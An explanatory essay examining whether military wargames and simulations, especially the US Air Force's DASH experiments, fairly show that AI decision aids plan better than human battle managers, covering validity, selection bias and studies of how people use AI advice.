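# Can wargames and simulations fairly show that AI decision aids beat humans?

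## The claim and what it assumes

In January 2026 the US Air Force reported that the best AI tool in an exercise called DASH-3 had produced battle plans of which 97 percent were viable, compared with 48 percent for human planners, who typically took around 19 minutes. The figures come from the service's own account, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). Similar reports have followed. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported faster decisions at a related event in May 2026, before the data analysis was finished. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, described the latest round in September. Whether results like these show that software gives better advice than people depends on how the exercise worked, and most of the vocabulary for describing that comes from wargaming.

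A wargame is a simulated conflict whose course depends on decisions players make during the game. Its modern form began in Prussia in the 1820s, when two officers, von Reiswitz and his son, wrote instructions for representing tactical maneuvers. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017), no single definition is generally accepted, though most focus on the players' decisions. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004), a study of how professional wargames fail, adds the condition that no actual forces take part. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* has the strictest definition, under which an event where an automated system makes the decisions is computer-assisted analysis, not a wargame.

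A simulation is a model, usually software, that computes the results of given actions. It can compute the results of players' moves in a wargame, or it can run without players. Without players, it can replay the same battle many times while the analyst changes only one thing, such as a sensor or a tactic. A wargame cannot be repeated this way, because people who face the same situation twice may well choose differently. But a wargame includes people making decisions, which matters a good deal if the question is about human judgment.

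A decision aid is software that recommends or assesses actions and leaves the choice to a person. Its recommendation is usually a course of action (COA), a candidate plan stating which forces do what, where and when. An AI opponent can win by playing well, but it advises no one. *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* (Harper, 2026) describes a tournament in which US service members face an AI-controlled adversary in simulated fights involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups.

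### From a plan to a score

Wargamers group the participants into cells and name the cells by color. The blue cell plays one's own side, the red cell plays the opponent, and the white cell runs and umpires the game. (The colors are not universal. The UK Ministry of Defence gives white to diplomats, humanitarians and other civilian bodies.)

In an invented example, a missile has cratered the runway at Blue's home base while three Blue fighters are in the air, each with fuel for 50 more minutes. Two other airfields are within reach: North, 20 minutes away, and South, 40 minutes away. Each airfield has one ground crew, which needs an hour to refuel and rearm a fighter and can work on only one at a time. Blue's decision aid offers two plans. Plan A sends all three fighters to North, where they will be ready to fly again after 80, 140 and 200 minutes. Plan B sends two to North and one to South,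 and the three will be ready after 80, 100 and 140 minutes.

The aid recommends Plan B based on its planning model, the picture of the world that an AI uses to choose its recommendation. Here that model includes only flying times, fuel and ground crews. Suppose a person in the blue cell looks at both plans and accepts the advice.

The plan can then earn a score in two ways. One is grading, which means scoring a plan on its merits, whether or not anyone plays it out. A panel of officers might read both plans and check whether there is enough fuel and whether the airfields can take the aircraft, and both plans would pass. The other way is to keep playing and let the white cell adjudicate, which means deciding the results of the players' moves. Kass's *A Framework for Understanding Experiments*, an introduction to military experiments for equipment testers, describes the usual sequence. Blue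 gives its course of action to the white cell, Red then plans a counter-move, and the white cell adjudicates with the help of simulations.

Suppose that South is within range of Red's missiles, North is not, and Red fires a missile at South after 60 minutes. Under Plan B, one fighter is there at that time. The white cell runs a simulation, which gives the missile an even chance of destroying the fighter. This simulation is the judging simulator, because the plan's score depends on its results. An umpire may accept its result, overrule it, or use professional experience instead of software. The British handbook lists all three as legitimate methods.

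With the same plans and the same missile, which plan wins depends on what the scorer chooses to count. If the scorer counts fighters ready to fly after 150 minutes, Plan A has two. Plan B has three if the missile misses and two if it hits, or 2.5 on average, so Plan B wins. If the scorer counts surviving fighters instead, Plan A wins because it keeps all three, while Plan B keeps 2.5 on average.

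The case is small but realistic. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that rerouting aircraft from a damaged base was one of the tasks in DASH-3. It also reports that, in the Air Force team's framework, generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward an executable plan.

### What an exercise is for

The military names these events inconsistently. Edwards, for example, uses "exercise", "experiment" and "event" for the same two weeks in Las Vegas. This inconsistency can hide a difference in purpose that directly affects what a score means.

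Many exercises exist to train people. The players practice making decisions, face the consequences and, ideally, feel free to fail. The white cell may steer the game toward the lesson it wants to teach, a practice the UK Ministry of Defence calls moderation. This is fine for training, but the final score then depends partly on the white cell's choices, so it would be a poor basis for ranking two planners.

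Other games explore a problem. In a 2026 wargame that Air Combat Command described, participants played through more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time, to give Air Force leaders insights into future concepts and force design. In *Getting the Most out of Your Wargame* (War on the Rocks, 2016), a guide for sponsors, Elizabeth Bartels advises designers to leave out whatever matters less to the problem, and accepts that they will sometimes have to adjust the design during play. That is sensible advice for a game meant to turn up surprises, but if the rules change after the humans play and before the software does, their results can no longer be fairly compared.

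Kass argues that early exploratory experiments should tolerate false positives, because discarding a good idea too soon is worse than carrying a bad one into the next trial. For large exercises, Kass goes further and recommends the scenario that gives the new capability its best chance, because a capability that fails there would most likely fail elsewhere too. The reasoning is sound, and failure under such favorable conditions is strong evidence against a tool. But readers of press releases should know that success under those conditions mostly justifies a harder trial.

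An exercise can also test a product. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* describes a project that tried language models in the jobs of a wargame one by one, including ruling on moves, assisting players and running whole factions. In the phase where AI played the entire game alone, the models told a coherent story but made critical procedural mistakes. This kind of test needs fixed tasks, repeated trials and measures chosen in advance. Those features make an exercise poor for training and worse for exploration, because players face the same problem repeatedly and have little room to try anything unusual.

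The advice to keep these purposes apart dates back to at least 1946. That year Philip Morse and George Kimball, two founders of operations research, wrote in a passage quoted by a tutorial at I/ITSEC, a US conference on military training and simulation, that an operational experiment is worthless if the people running it treat it like any other tactical exercise. Francis McHugh of the US Naval War College wrote in 1966, in a passage that the British handbook reprints, that a game works better when its designers aim it at one primary objective, either to give commanders experience in making decisions or to give them information for making them. Weuve and colleagues call a game healthy if it meets its own objectives, so a healthy training game can be worthless as evidence about software through no fault of its designers.

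One event may also serve several purposes. According to Edwards, the DASH event of September 2026 tested the tools, a joint crew under a Space Force officer, and a way of buying software in which developers work on the same floor as operators.

### Six premises

The AI scored higher than the humans in the exercise, and the claim is that its advice is therefore better than human judgment. This inference requires six premises.

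1. Both sides faced the same task on comparable terms. Suppose the aid receives the fuel states and airfield data as a clean table, while the human planners have to collect them by radio. If the aid then does better, the table may be the reason, and planners who had the same table might have caught up.

2. The measure tracks decision quality. In the airbase example Plan B wins on aircraft ready and loses on aircraft surviving. When the measure is the wrong one, the AI has still done better at something, perhaps something useful like speed, but nobody has learned whether it decides better.

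3. The judging was impartial. Judges who know which plan came from the machine may favor it because they work for the program that paid for it, or mark it down because they distrust software. Either way the score is partly a fact about the judges.

4. The simulator did not favor the AI's assumptions. Imagine that the judging simulator, like the aid's planning model, leaves out Red's missiles. Plan B now wins every time. A human planner who kept all three fighters out of missile range would lose points for knowing something that neither piece of software contained.

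5. Neither learning nor chance explains the gap. Kass gives the example of a two-day exercise with old sensors on the first day and new ones on the second: the operators may find more targets on day two simply because they practiced on day one. Chance needs no such story. In a single play of Plan B the missile misses half the time, and an observer who saw only that play would think the plan had no drawback at all.

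6. The result holds outside the exercise. If it does not, the AI may really have been better, but only there. At a real airfield the ground crew may have left, the fuel figures may be an hour old, and Red may have more than one missile.

If a premise is false, the exercise is no longer a reason to think the AI's advice is excellent, though the advice may still be excellent. A flawed exercise can also make the aid look worse than it is, for example when the simulator leaves out something the aid handles well or a judge is biased against computers.

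No single remedy works for all the premises. More trials will deal with luck, but they won't correct a judging simulator that shares the aid's blind spot. They may even do harm, because a thousand runs in a simulator that leaves out missiles give a very precise estimate of Plan B's performance that applies only to a world without them.

Researchers sort problems like these by whether they affect internal or external validity. Internal validity is the degree to which the aid, and nothing else, caused a difference seen in the exercise. External validity is the degree to which a result from the exercise holds outside it. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity*, a guide for social scientists, traces the notion of internal validity to the psychologist Donald Campbell and ties it to the particular group of people under study. Unequal conditions, biased judges, a simulator that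 favors the aid, practice and luck all threaten internal validity. The sixth premise is a claim of external validity. The choice of measure fits neither category neatly, because an aid can cause a difference that reappears in the field but is still a difference in the wrong thing.

Validity in this sense is a property of the conclusions drawn from an exercise, not of the exercise itself. Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*, define it as "the approximate truth of an inference". The same exercise can therefore strongly support the claim that a tool produced plans in under a minute but barely support the claim that commanders should prefer its plans to their staff's.

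Kass turned the two terms into four requirements for a military experiment. Participants must be able to use the new capability, and experimenters must be able to detect a change, isolate the reason for it and relate the result to actual operations. The US Army's Maneuver Battle Lab still uses the last three, and *A Hybrid Approach to Combat Simulation Experimentation* (Willis, Bayer and colleagues, 2023) restates them almost unchanged. The first has no counterpart among the six premises, because if a tool scored higher, its users were evidently able to use it. But it matters when an aid loses. Kass calls it almost a truism that the main lesson of most experiments is that the new capability was not ready. If an aid loses because its users had only an hour's training, that result does not show that its advice is bad.

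Kass also holds that no single experiment can satisfy all four. Tight control over what the players see and do makes it easier to find a difference and trace its cause, but makes the event less like a war. Free play against a thinking enemy does the reverse. On this view, experimenters who expect a small effect and need to identify its cause should favor control, while those who expect a large effect and want to know whether ordinary units will see it should favor realism.

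## Whether the humans and the AI were compared on equal terms

The US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments lean toward realism, with working crews, a crowded scenario and time pressure. At each event, software teams spend about two weeks in Las Vegas writing tools for one small part of the job of a battle manager, who directs aircraft and weapons during a fight. Serving battle managers try out the tools in a simulated battle. The parts come from the Air Force's Transformational Model, which, according to DefenseScoop, breaks command and control into 52 subfunctions, each describing one decision.

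The series is a good case for checking whether the humans and the AI were compared on equal terms, because its director has described in some detail where the terms differed.

### The experiments and their results

The Air Force tried the format in September 2024, when eight companies and a military team spent a week on software for generating courses of action. In *Optimizing decision advantage through human-machine team experimentation*, Henley quotes Colonel Christopher Cannon, then head of the program, as saying the first results "certainly exceeded human ability". But Cannon thought the data were not yet good enough for final conclusions.

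DASH-1 followed in April 2025. Its task was to work out which actions toward something on the battlefield are possible, permissible and desirable. Four companies and a military team wrote the software, and US and Canadian battle managers used it. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) described two phases. The battle managers first worked through a scenario with only their existing tools and training, then through a similar but not identical one with the new software. With the software, average decision time fell to a seventh of what it had been. The software responded to more than twice as many dilemmas as the humans alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reported that these solutions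 ranged from striking an enemy target to refueling friendly planes. Cannon said the software's errors were on par with human error.

The seven-fold figure is for people working with the software, while the count of dilemmas compares the software with people working without it. Because the unaided run came first, some of the speed-up may be due to practice.

In DASH-2, held in July 2025, the task was to choose the best available weapon system against an identified target. Six companies and a military team took part, and the final demonstrations compared crews working alone with crews using the software. Henley reported in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software responded in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as the human-only teams.

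Other accounts of DASH-2 report different speeds. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the program, said the software was 16 times as fast as people, and an airman recalled that the unaided process took about ten minutes. Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the same team, told reporters that the software generated ten plans in roughly eight seconds, while people took about 16 minutes to generate three. By those numbers, the software finished its batch 120 times faster, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated that it was about 400 times faster per plan. All these figures could be correct if they describe different tools, or if timing started and stopped at different points, but none of the accounts gives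 those details.

Henley reported that the AI's accuracy was on par with human performance. Claude was more guarded, saying that its plans were not necessarily all viable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without considering that the sky is cloudy. Both statements can be true, because software can match human accuracy and still produce many unworkable plans if people do too. Ohlund also said that one company's recommendations were about 70 percent valid and that a single fix to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent, but that higher figure is an estimate for a version that did not compete.

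The figures of 97 and 48 percent come from DASH-3, held in September 2025. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Request for Proposal (RFP) for Transformational Model* (2025) describes a task in which the planner starts with a weapon already matched to a target and works out what else the attack needs, in what order, and where everyone ends up afterward. A bomber, for example, might need tankers, surveillance and something to suppress the air defenses. Six companies and a military team again wrote tools, this time for US, Canadian and British operators. The tools produced each answer in less than a minute, and Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs. But Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

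The software was about as accurate as people in DASH-1 and DASH-2, and a tool was much more accurate than people only in DASH-3. The published evidence that AI plans better, as opposed to faster, therefore comes from one tool at one event.

The 2026 events have added little evidence on this question. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* says that MASH, the May event with the early reports of faster decisions, chained three tools from different companies. One recommended actions, the next matched weapons to them and the third built the plans. Henley (2026), in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quoted a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking the week before and could now do five or six. Elizabeth Frost, who led the event for the research laboratory, reported a remarkable increase in the volume and quality of plans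 in the second week but gave no numbers.

A photo caption in U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* suggests that the DASH round the Air Force reported in September 2026 took place in July. The caption describes tools that recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action, but Air Force Research Laboratory's *Call 02 DASH* (2026) had invited tools for posturing and sustaining assets. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, described baseline runs and runs with the companies' tools, again without figures for speed or accuracy. Ohlund said that the scenarios now include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are probably closer to those in war, but they will make it harder to measure the share of correct plans.

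### The best tool and the ordinary human

The 97 percent figure is for the best tool in DASH-3, while the 48 percent figure is for human planners in general. Ohlund disclosed this from the start, calling the winner "best in machine-class". But the comparison favors the software, partly for a statistical reason.

Suppose six tools each truly get 70 percent of problems right. They all face the same 20 problems, and their mistakes are independent. Each tool would average 14 right answers over many such tests, but in any one test some would score higher or lower by chance. The best score of the six would average about 16.5, or a little over 82 percent. An organizer who reports only that score would therefore overstate the winner's ability by about 12 percentage points on average, even without cheating.

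Picking the best crew would raise the humans' score too. If six crews each had a true success rate of 48 percent, the top score among them would average about 62 percent on 20 problems by luck alone. Real crews also differ in skill, so the best might do better still. A fair comparison would match the best tool with the best crew, or the average tool with the average crew.

Luck probably does not explain the whole gap if the test was large. A score of 97 percent, if it is a simple share of plans, requires at least 29 plans, because one failure among fewer would give 96 percent or less. If six tools each had a true success rate of 70 percent, the best of them would score that high on 29 separate problems about once in 400 tries.

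A test may involve far more plans than problems. In DASH-2, two companies each generated more than 6,000 plans for roughly 20 problems, or about 300 per problem. Plans for the same problem tend to succeed or fail together, because one misread spreadsheet can spoil them all. If a test had only five problems, and each tool's plans for a problem were either all good or all bad, six tools that each had a 70 percent chance of solving any given problem would have about two chances in three of producing at least one perfect score, however many plans they generated. For DASH-3, neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the number of problems or the other tools' scores.

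The Air Force will buy only the best tool, so the comparison should measure how well that tool usually performs rather than how well it did on its best day. The standard remedy is to pick the winner on one set of problems and then test it on a fresh set. In the example above, the winner would fall back to about 70 percent. MASH drew on software from the first three DASH events and might have served as such a second test, but the published accounts of it contain no scores for any tool.

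### Which humans

A comparison of AI and humans also depends on which humans take part. SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, which draws on interviews with the organizers, describes junior and senior participants rotating through the seats at DASH-3. Most had trained for Air Force air operations. Some of the problems were of that kind, but others involved an anomalous electromagnetic signal or a disabled Navy vessel adrift at sea. Breaking Defense mentions an enlisted airman with two years' training who had no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. Ohlund confirmed that the team had deliberately taken the operators outside their normal training.

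The same thing had happened at DASH-2, where the available weapons included Army missile defense batteries and Navy destroyers. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger told DefenseScoop that the experience revealed a personal lack of training in other services' systems. When looking for a sensor, Mucheberger automatically thought of a reconnaissance aircraft, although a satellite might do the job without endangering a crew.

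The 48 percent figure therefore measures how a group of mostly air specialists handled problems that fell partly within other specialties. That is useful if the Air Force is deciding whether to give the tool to these same crews. It is much weaker evidence about human judgment in general, because a naval planner might have found the drifting ship routine. A broader claim needs a comparison group that includes the relevant experts, as a joint headquarters normally would. In MASH, Space Force personnel sat alongside the Air Force battle managers, which was a step in this direction.

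The operators also had to work with unfamiliar data. They normally use classified networks that hold real performance figures, but getting new software approved for those networks can take months, so the organizers used unclassified approximations. Breaking Defense points out that the data were new to the software too, but the substitution probably put the operators at a greater disadvantage. Unlike software that was never given a missile's real range, an experienced planner who knows it has to set it aside and remember an invented number.

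### The same briefing, differently prepared

Both sides received the same written information, a briefing package of about 20 pages. It ranged from the commander's intent, a broad statement of what the commander wants to achieve, to spreadsheets of missiles and jammers with their odds of defeating a given target.

In practice the people often felt overwhelmed and forgot or misremembered details under pressure, whereas "The computer does not forget," as Ohlund put it. The company behind the winning tool had also prepared the briefing material beforehand by normalizing the data, adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the narrative passages into a form the tool could use. Such preparation is a legitimate part of building software, but it means the winning score reflects both the tool and the developers who had gone through the briefing line by line.

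The published results don't show how much of the gap comes from that preparation. Researchers could test this by giving some crews the cleaned-up data in a searchable table, without the AI. If their plans improved from 48 percent to, say, 80 percent, most of the advantage would come from having the facts at hand, and a good spreadsheet would provide much of the benefit. If their plans barely improved, the tool would be doing something with the facts that the crews could not.

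The under-a-minute figure also excludes preparation time. Developers can do the preparation once and reuse it for many plans, so the omission hardly matters in a stable scenario. In a war, somebody would have to keep doing it as weapons ran out and the enemy fielded new ones. The DASH-2 teams already struggled to combine data from different sources, and one of the battle managers, Captain Steven Mohan, said their tools sometimes failed to recognize a specific message.

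Weather may also have given the two sides different problems to solve. The simulation could not fully represent it, so at DASH-3 people added it by hand, announcing airfield closures and delays as the scenario unfolded. It is unclear from Henley's account whether the software had to plan around these announcements or only the crews received them. Claude's example of a bad plan from DASH-2 involved clouds, so it would help to know whether the 97 percent includes plans that bad weather could have spoiled.

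### An hour under pressure

The operators had one hour to solve their problems. That is practically unlimited time for software that answers in under a minute, but people who need 19 minutes per answer can finish about three, working on one at a time. The organizers also put the operators under stress on purpose. Ohlund explained that the operators had to produce a plan at once while dealing with other demands, rather than sit waiting for a problem.

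An identical time limit can therefore be unequal, because it constrains only the humans. People make more mistakes when they hurry, and the 48 percent measures how well they planned at one pace. If other crews had been given a whole afternoon for the same problems and had reached 90 percent, the tool's advantage would have come mostly from the time limit. If they had stayed near 50 percent, better planning by the tool would be a much more likely explanation. The difference matters to buyers, because a headquarters that plans days ahead has little use for a tool whose only advantage disappears when people have time to think.

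### One step out of 13

The figures from DASH-3 cover only one of the 13 planning steps. Ohlund told SIGNAL Media that generating courses of action was "just one small portion of the larger apparatus".

Invented numbers can illustrate how much this can matter. If each of the 13 steps took people 19 minutes, the whole process would take a little over four hours. A tool that cut one step to a minute would save 18 minutes, or about 7 percent. Errors also accumulate. If software performed all 13 steps, got each one right 97 percent of the time and made its mistakes independently, only about two-thirds of the finished plans would be free of error. People checking the work along the way could catch some of those mistakes, but checking would use up some of the time saved.

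A comparison on a single step also ignores what each side does well at other steps. People might be worse than the AI at listing options but better at noticing that an order makes no sense, or they might be worse at both. MASH linked three of the functions and could show how errors carry over from one to the next, if the Air Force publishes error rates for the linked functions.

### The reply that war is unfair too

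Officers from the program answer most of these complaints by saying that real battle managers will also face unfamiliar problems under pressure. Colonel Jonathan Zall told DefenseScoop that such problems "don't respect the boundaries of our services", so battle managers have to find solutions that go beyond Air Force assets. Ohlund similarly said of MASH that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation but, like any good staff officer, has to prepare the options for the general who does.

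This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the scenarios were rigged. If crews will one day have only an hour to plan around a drifting ship, with no naval officer to consult, an experiment under those conditions is more informative than one with rested specialists in a quiet room. It would be odd to raise the human score by removing the difficulties that made the Air Force want a decision aid.

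But the reply supports a narrower conclusion than the headlines suggest: crews like these, in a situation like this, could get more workable plans from the winning tool than they would produce alone. Because the crews lacked familiar data, relevant training and enough time, it does not support the claim that AI has better judgment than people.

The realism was also one-sided. The organizers put the people under a realistic amount of stress, whereas the winning tool had a complete briefing that its developers had cleaned up in advance. An even-handed test would also subject the tools to the difficulties software faces in war, such as late or contradictory reports, jammed data links, and the absence of the developers, who often sat next to the operators at DASH-2. Nothing in the accounts of DASH-3 suggests that the tools had to cope with degraded data to the extent that the people had to cope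 with stress.

### What the results support

For DASH-3, Henley and Breaking Defense do not report how many plans were graded, who graded them, whether the graders knew which plans came from software, or how widely the scores varied among tools or crews. A reader would need these facts to weigh the 97 percent against the 48. For example, the result would be evidence about AI planning in general if the other tools scored around 90 percent, but only about one company's tool if they scored around 40. Fuller data may well exist, because the Air Force Research Laboratory's 711th Human Performance Wing, which studies how people work with machines, measured performance and workload at DASH-2 and was a partner in DASH-3.

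The evidence on speed is much better. It comes from several events with different tasks and participants, and the gap is too large for the unequal terms to explain. Even if familiar data, the right specialists and a well-organized briefing had cut the crews' time at DASH-3 by two-thirds, from 19 minutes to about six, software that answers in under a minute would still have been at least six times faster. The gap in the number of options is also too large to explain this way, since no plausible improvement in training would let a crew write 300 solutions per problem in an hour. DASH-3 also supports the modest claim that at least one tool, given well-prepared data, can produce plans that nearly all satisfy whoever did the grading.

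It is less clear how much of this speed reaches the commander. Claude's figures for DASH-2 imply that software alone is more than a hundred times faster than people. The gains reported for people working with software are smaller, about sevenfold in DASH-1 and five- or sixfold in the captain's account of MASH. The tasks differed, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but a smaller gain is to be expected if somebody has to read the output. At ten seconds each, reading 300 plans takes 50 minutes. The tools rank their recommendations so that nobody has to read them all, but this helps only as far as the operator can trust the ranking.

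The research laboratory's questions for DASH-3 were mostly about how people and software work together. It asked how many decisions the human-machine team would recognize or miss, how quickly and accurately the team would decide, and how confident the operator would be in the result. The 97 percent figure describes what the software generated, not what a crew decided after seeing it, so it can't be used to answer any of these questions.

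## Testing the aid in the hands of its users

How much a decision aid helps depends on what people do with its advice. Reports about military AI tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- The AI alone beats people alone.
- People with the AI beat people alone.
- People with the AI beat the AI alone.

The DASH-3 result that Breaking Defense reported compares the AI alone with people alone. A headquarters that wants to give the software to its staff needs to know whether staff who have it do better than staff who don't. If the headquarters is thinking of letting the software decide, it also needs to know whether staff using the software do better than the software alone.

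An AI can outperform people without helping them. In a hypothetical set of 100 planning problems, each with one right answer, a crew working alone solves 60 and the aid solves 80. The crew does no better when it sees the aid's advice, because it rejects most of the good advice on problems it would have gotten wrong and drops several of its own right answers in favor of bad advice.

| Who finds the right answer alone | Problems | Crew's right answers with the aid |
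|---|---|---|
| Both | 50 | 50 |
| Only the aid | 30 | 6 |
| Only the crew | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 58 |

The crew does slightly worse with an aid that is right 80 percent of the time than it did with no aid. In this example, the aid helps only if the crew gains more correct answers by accepting good advice than it loses by accepting bad advice. The crew beats the aid only if it rejects more bad advice than good. A crew that accepted the good advice 25 times out of 30 and the bad advice three times out of 10 would get 82 answers right, compared with 80 for the aid alone or for a crew that followed every recommendation.

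The crew in the table is an unusually poor judge of advice. If it had tossed a coin every time it disagreed with the aid, it would have averaged 70, because the aid is right more often than the crew. Advice from a better planner can do harm only if its mistakes are much more persuasive than its good ideas, or if reading it makes the crew perform worse.

### An assistant that took attention

Price, Coutino and colleagues (2025) report signs of such a drawback in *Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making*. The simulation company CAE and the UK Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, Dstl, carried out the study together. Ten CAE employees, none with military experience, guarded a simulated site with a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. They had to send a unit to investigate each threat and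 then the right one to resolve it.

Everyone played four rounds, one for each combination of low or high demand, with or without the assistant. The order varied so that practice would not favor either condition. Low-demand rounds had five threats, one after another, over ten minutes, while high-demand rounds had 14, several of which could be active at once. The assistant consisted of three language models, all of which the players could ignore. One wrote an overall plan at the start, another suggested the next step as events unfolded, and the third answered questions.

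Under high demand, the players investigated 84 percent of the threats without the assistant and only 67 percent with it, a loss of about two threats in 14. They resolved about the same share either way, 42 percent without it and 41 percent with it. Under low demand the differences were small and could have been due to chance. The assistant made no clear difference to response times at either level of demand. The players probably missed more threats with the assistant because its text drew their attention away from the simulation. An eye tracker showed that they spent about a fifth of their time looking at the text, and the time they spent watching the simulation fell by about a quarter.

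The experiment had no AI-only condition, and nobody scored the advice against a correct answer. The results therefore don't show whether following the advice would have resolved 90 percent of the threats or 30 percent, or whether the players were right to ignore it. The researchers read the logs and found most suggestions credible, though the assistant once offered additional armed units that did not exist.

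Ten novices doing a fairly simple task are also weak evidence about trained operators. The language models are old, and newer ones would probably give better advice, though users would still have to read it. But Price and colleagues tested the same people without the assistant, so they could see that its plausible advice had failed to help, even though a demonstration of the assistant alone would have looked like a success.

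### Officers with a planning tool

Experienced officers benefited more from an earlier tool that the US Army tried at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. *AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes the experiment with ICCES, a set of linked programs for brigade planning. The officers sketched a course of action and described it in structured sentences. The software then worked out the detailed schedule, including routes, supplies, likely losses and enemy reactions.

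Eight majors and lieutenant colonels took part. After four hours of training, they split into two groups of similar skill. One group planned by hand and the other with ICCES, and the next day they swapped methods on a similar scenario. Estimated mission time and friendly losses were roughly the same with both methods, and the authors thought ICCES could save several hours. They warned that the experiment was too small for statistical claims, and that the teams may have changed between the two days as the members got used to each other.

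The officers edited only 10 to 15 percent of the entries in the computer's schedule. Rasch and colleagues took this as a sign that the officers agreed with the rest. But they also observed that the officers had trouble understanding the schedule, which was unusually long and detailed. The officers may have left some entries unchanged because they didn't understand them well enough to object. The experimenters could have checked this by planting a few errors and counting how many the officers caught. They could also have scored the schedule before and after the edits to see whether the officers improved it.

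In 2025 and 2026, students and instructors at the Army's Command and General Staff College tried language models in similar planning work. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026) described a November 2025 exercise in which two groups of 16 officers used a model to compute the results of each turn. Together they played nine turns in under three hours, while teams working by hand finished one or two each. The model also detected a fuel shortage that the logistics planners had missed.

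According to Small Wars Journal, the officers with AI identified 40 percent more risks and branches (possible departures from the plan). But people who play several times as many turns will run into more risks, so part of this increase may result from the gain in speed. The article mentions no random assignment, and students had helped build the tool, so they may have been unusually keen or capable.

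A trial reported in Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* in February 2026 had no comparison group. A staff wargamed two plans while a language model adjudicated, so the model served more as an umpire than as an adviser. It once predicted that three friendly companies attacking more than five enemy companies would keep 75 percent of their strength and cut the enemy to 40 percent. The staff thought this too optimistic. Its explanation cited fully effective air and artillery support, which the staff had assumed would be marginal. With both set to marginal, the friendly figure fell to 55 percent.

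The authors concluded that the model's logic was sound and that it had exposed a hidden assumption. It may have exposed one, but the rerun shows only that the model's answer moves in a sensible direction when its inputs change, and 75 percent could still be wrong. Without an independent answer to compare against, nobody can tell whether the staff corrected its own mistake or dropped a sound objection because the explanation was fluent.

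The college's next trial came closer to testing the AI alone. Small Wars Journal's *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (2026) compared 14 students, who took about five hours to analyze a mission with little AI support, with two students whose AI agents wrote the same products in two hours. That reduced the work from roughly 70 person-hours to four, a large saving if the products were equally good. But the authors defined a score of 100 percent as an exact match with the human version, so the AI could not outscore the students, even though the authors found its mission statement clearer. Its briefing scored 60 percent overall, and 90 percent without the slides that needed maps or diagrams.

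### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject its correct advice. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, described an apparent case of automation bias in a game at the US Army War College in July 2025. A team asked a language model for a plan and got one that ignored limits on resources. The team noticed the flaw about half an hour into play, but one member still deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team recovered, and Wilcox and Metcalf call this evidence anecdotal.

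*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) measured the same tendency in a survey experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, in May 2025. Each cadet had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most trials, the cadet then saw a recommendation labelled as coming from either an AI or a human analyst, and could keep or change the original answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had taken the same test in 2022.

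When the AI's advice was wrong on the easier trials, the cadets switched to the wrong answer about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent, after adjustment for age, practice scores and other differences. The authors also give lower figures, 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are apparently shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those where the advice was right.

The algorithm aversion figures, 44.4 percent for the cadets and 45.1 percent for the public, are harder to interpret because they seem to have the same denominator. If the advice was right in only half of those trials, the cadets kept their first answer in nearly nine out of ten of that half. Many probably did so because it was already right. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

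The cadets responded about equally to the AI and the human analyst, but they switched answers nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. The paper describes this as well-calibrated trust. It might be in real life, but in this survey the label was uninformative, because advisers described as extensively tested were wrong as often as the others. It is also unclear how much of the cadets' advantage came from military education. In practice rounds, members of the public chose correctly between two options only 52 percent of the time, barely better than guessing, so many of them may have had no firm judgment to defend. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the two groups also took the test three years apart.

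Automation bias does not by itself make an aid harmful. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions on skin conditions without knowing that the model's answers were sometimes wrong. As the title indicates, their accuracy rose overall, even though they sometimes relied on false answers. An exercise that reports only how often users followed bad advice therefore omits the benefit they got from good advice.

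### What other fields have found

Military experiments of this kind are scarce. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams, and only seven concerned aviation, the military or space. A larger body of evidence comes from tasks such as diagnosing patients, judging images and writing.

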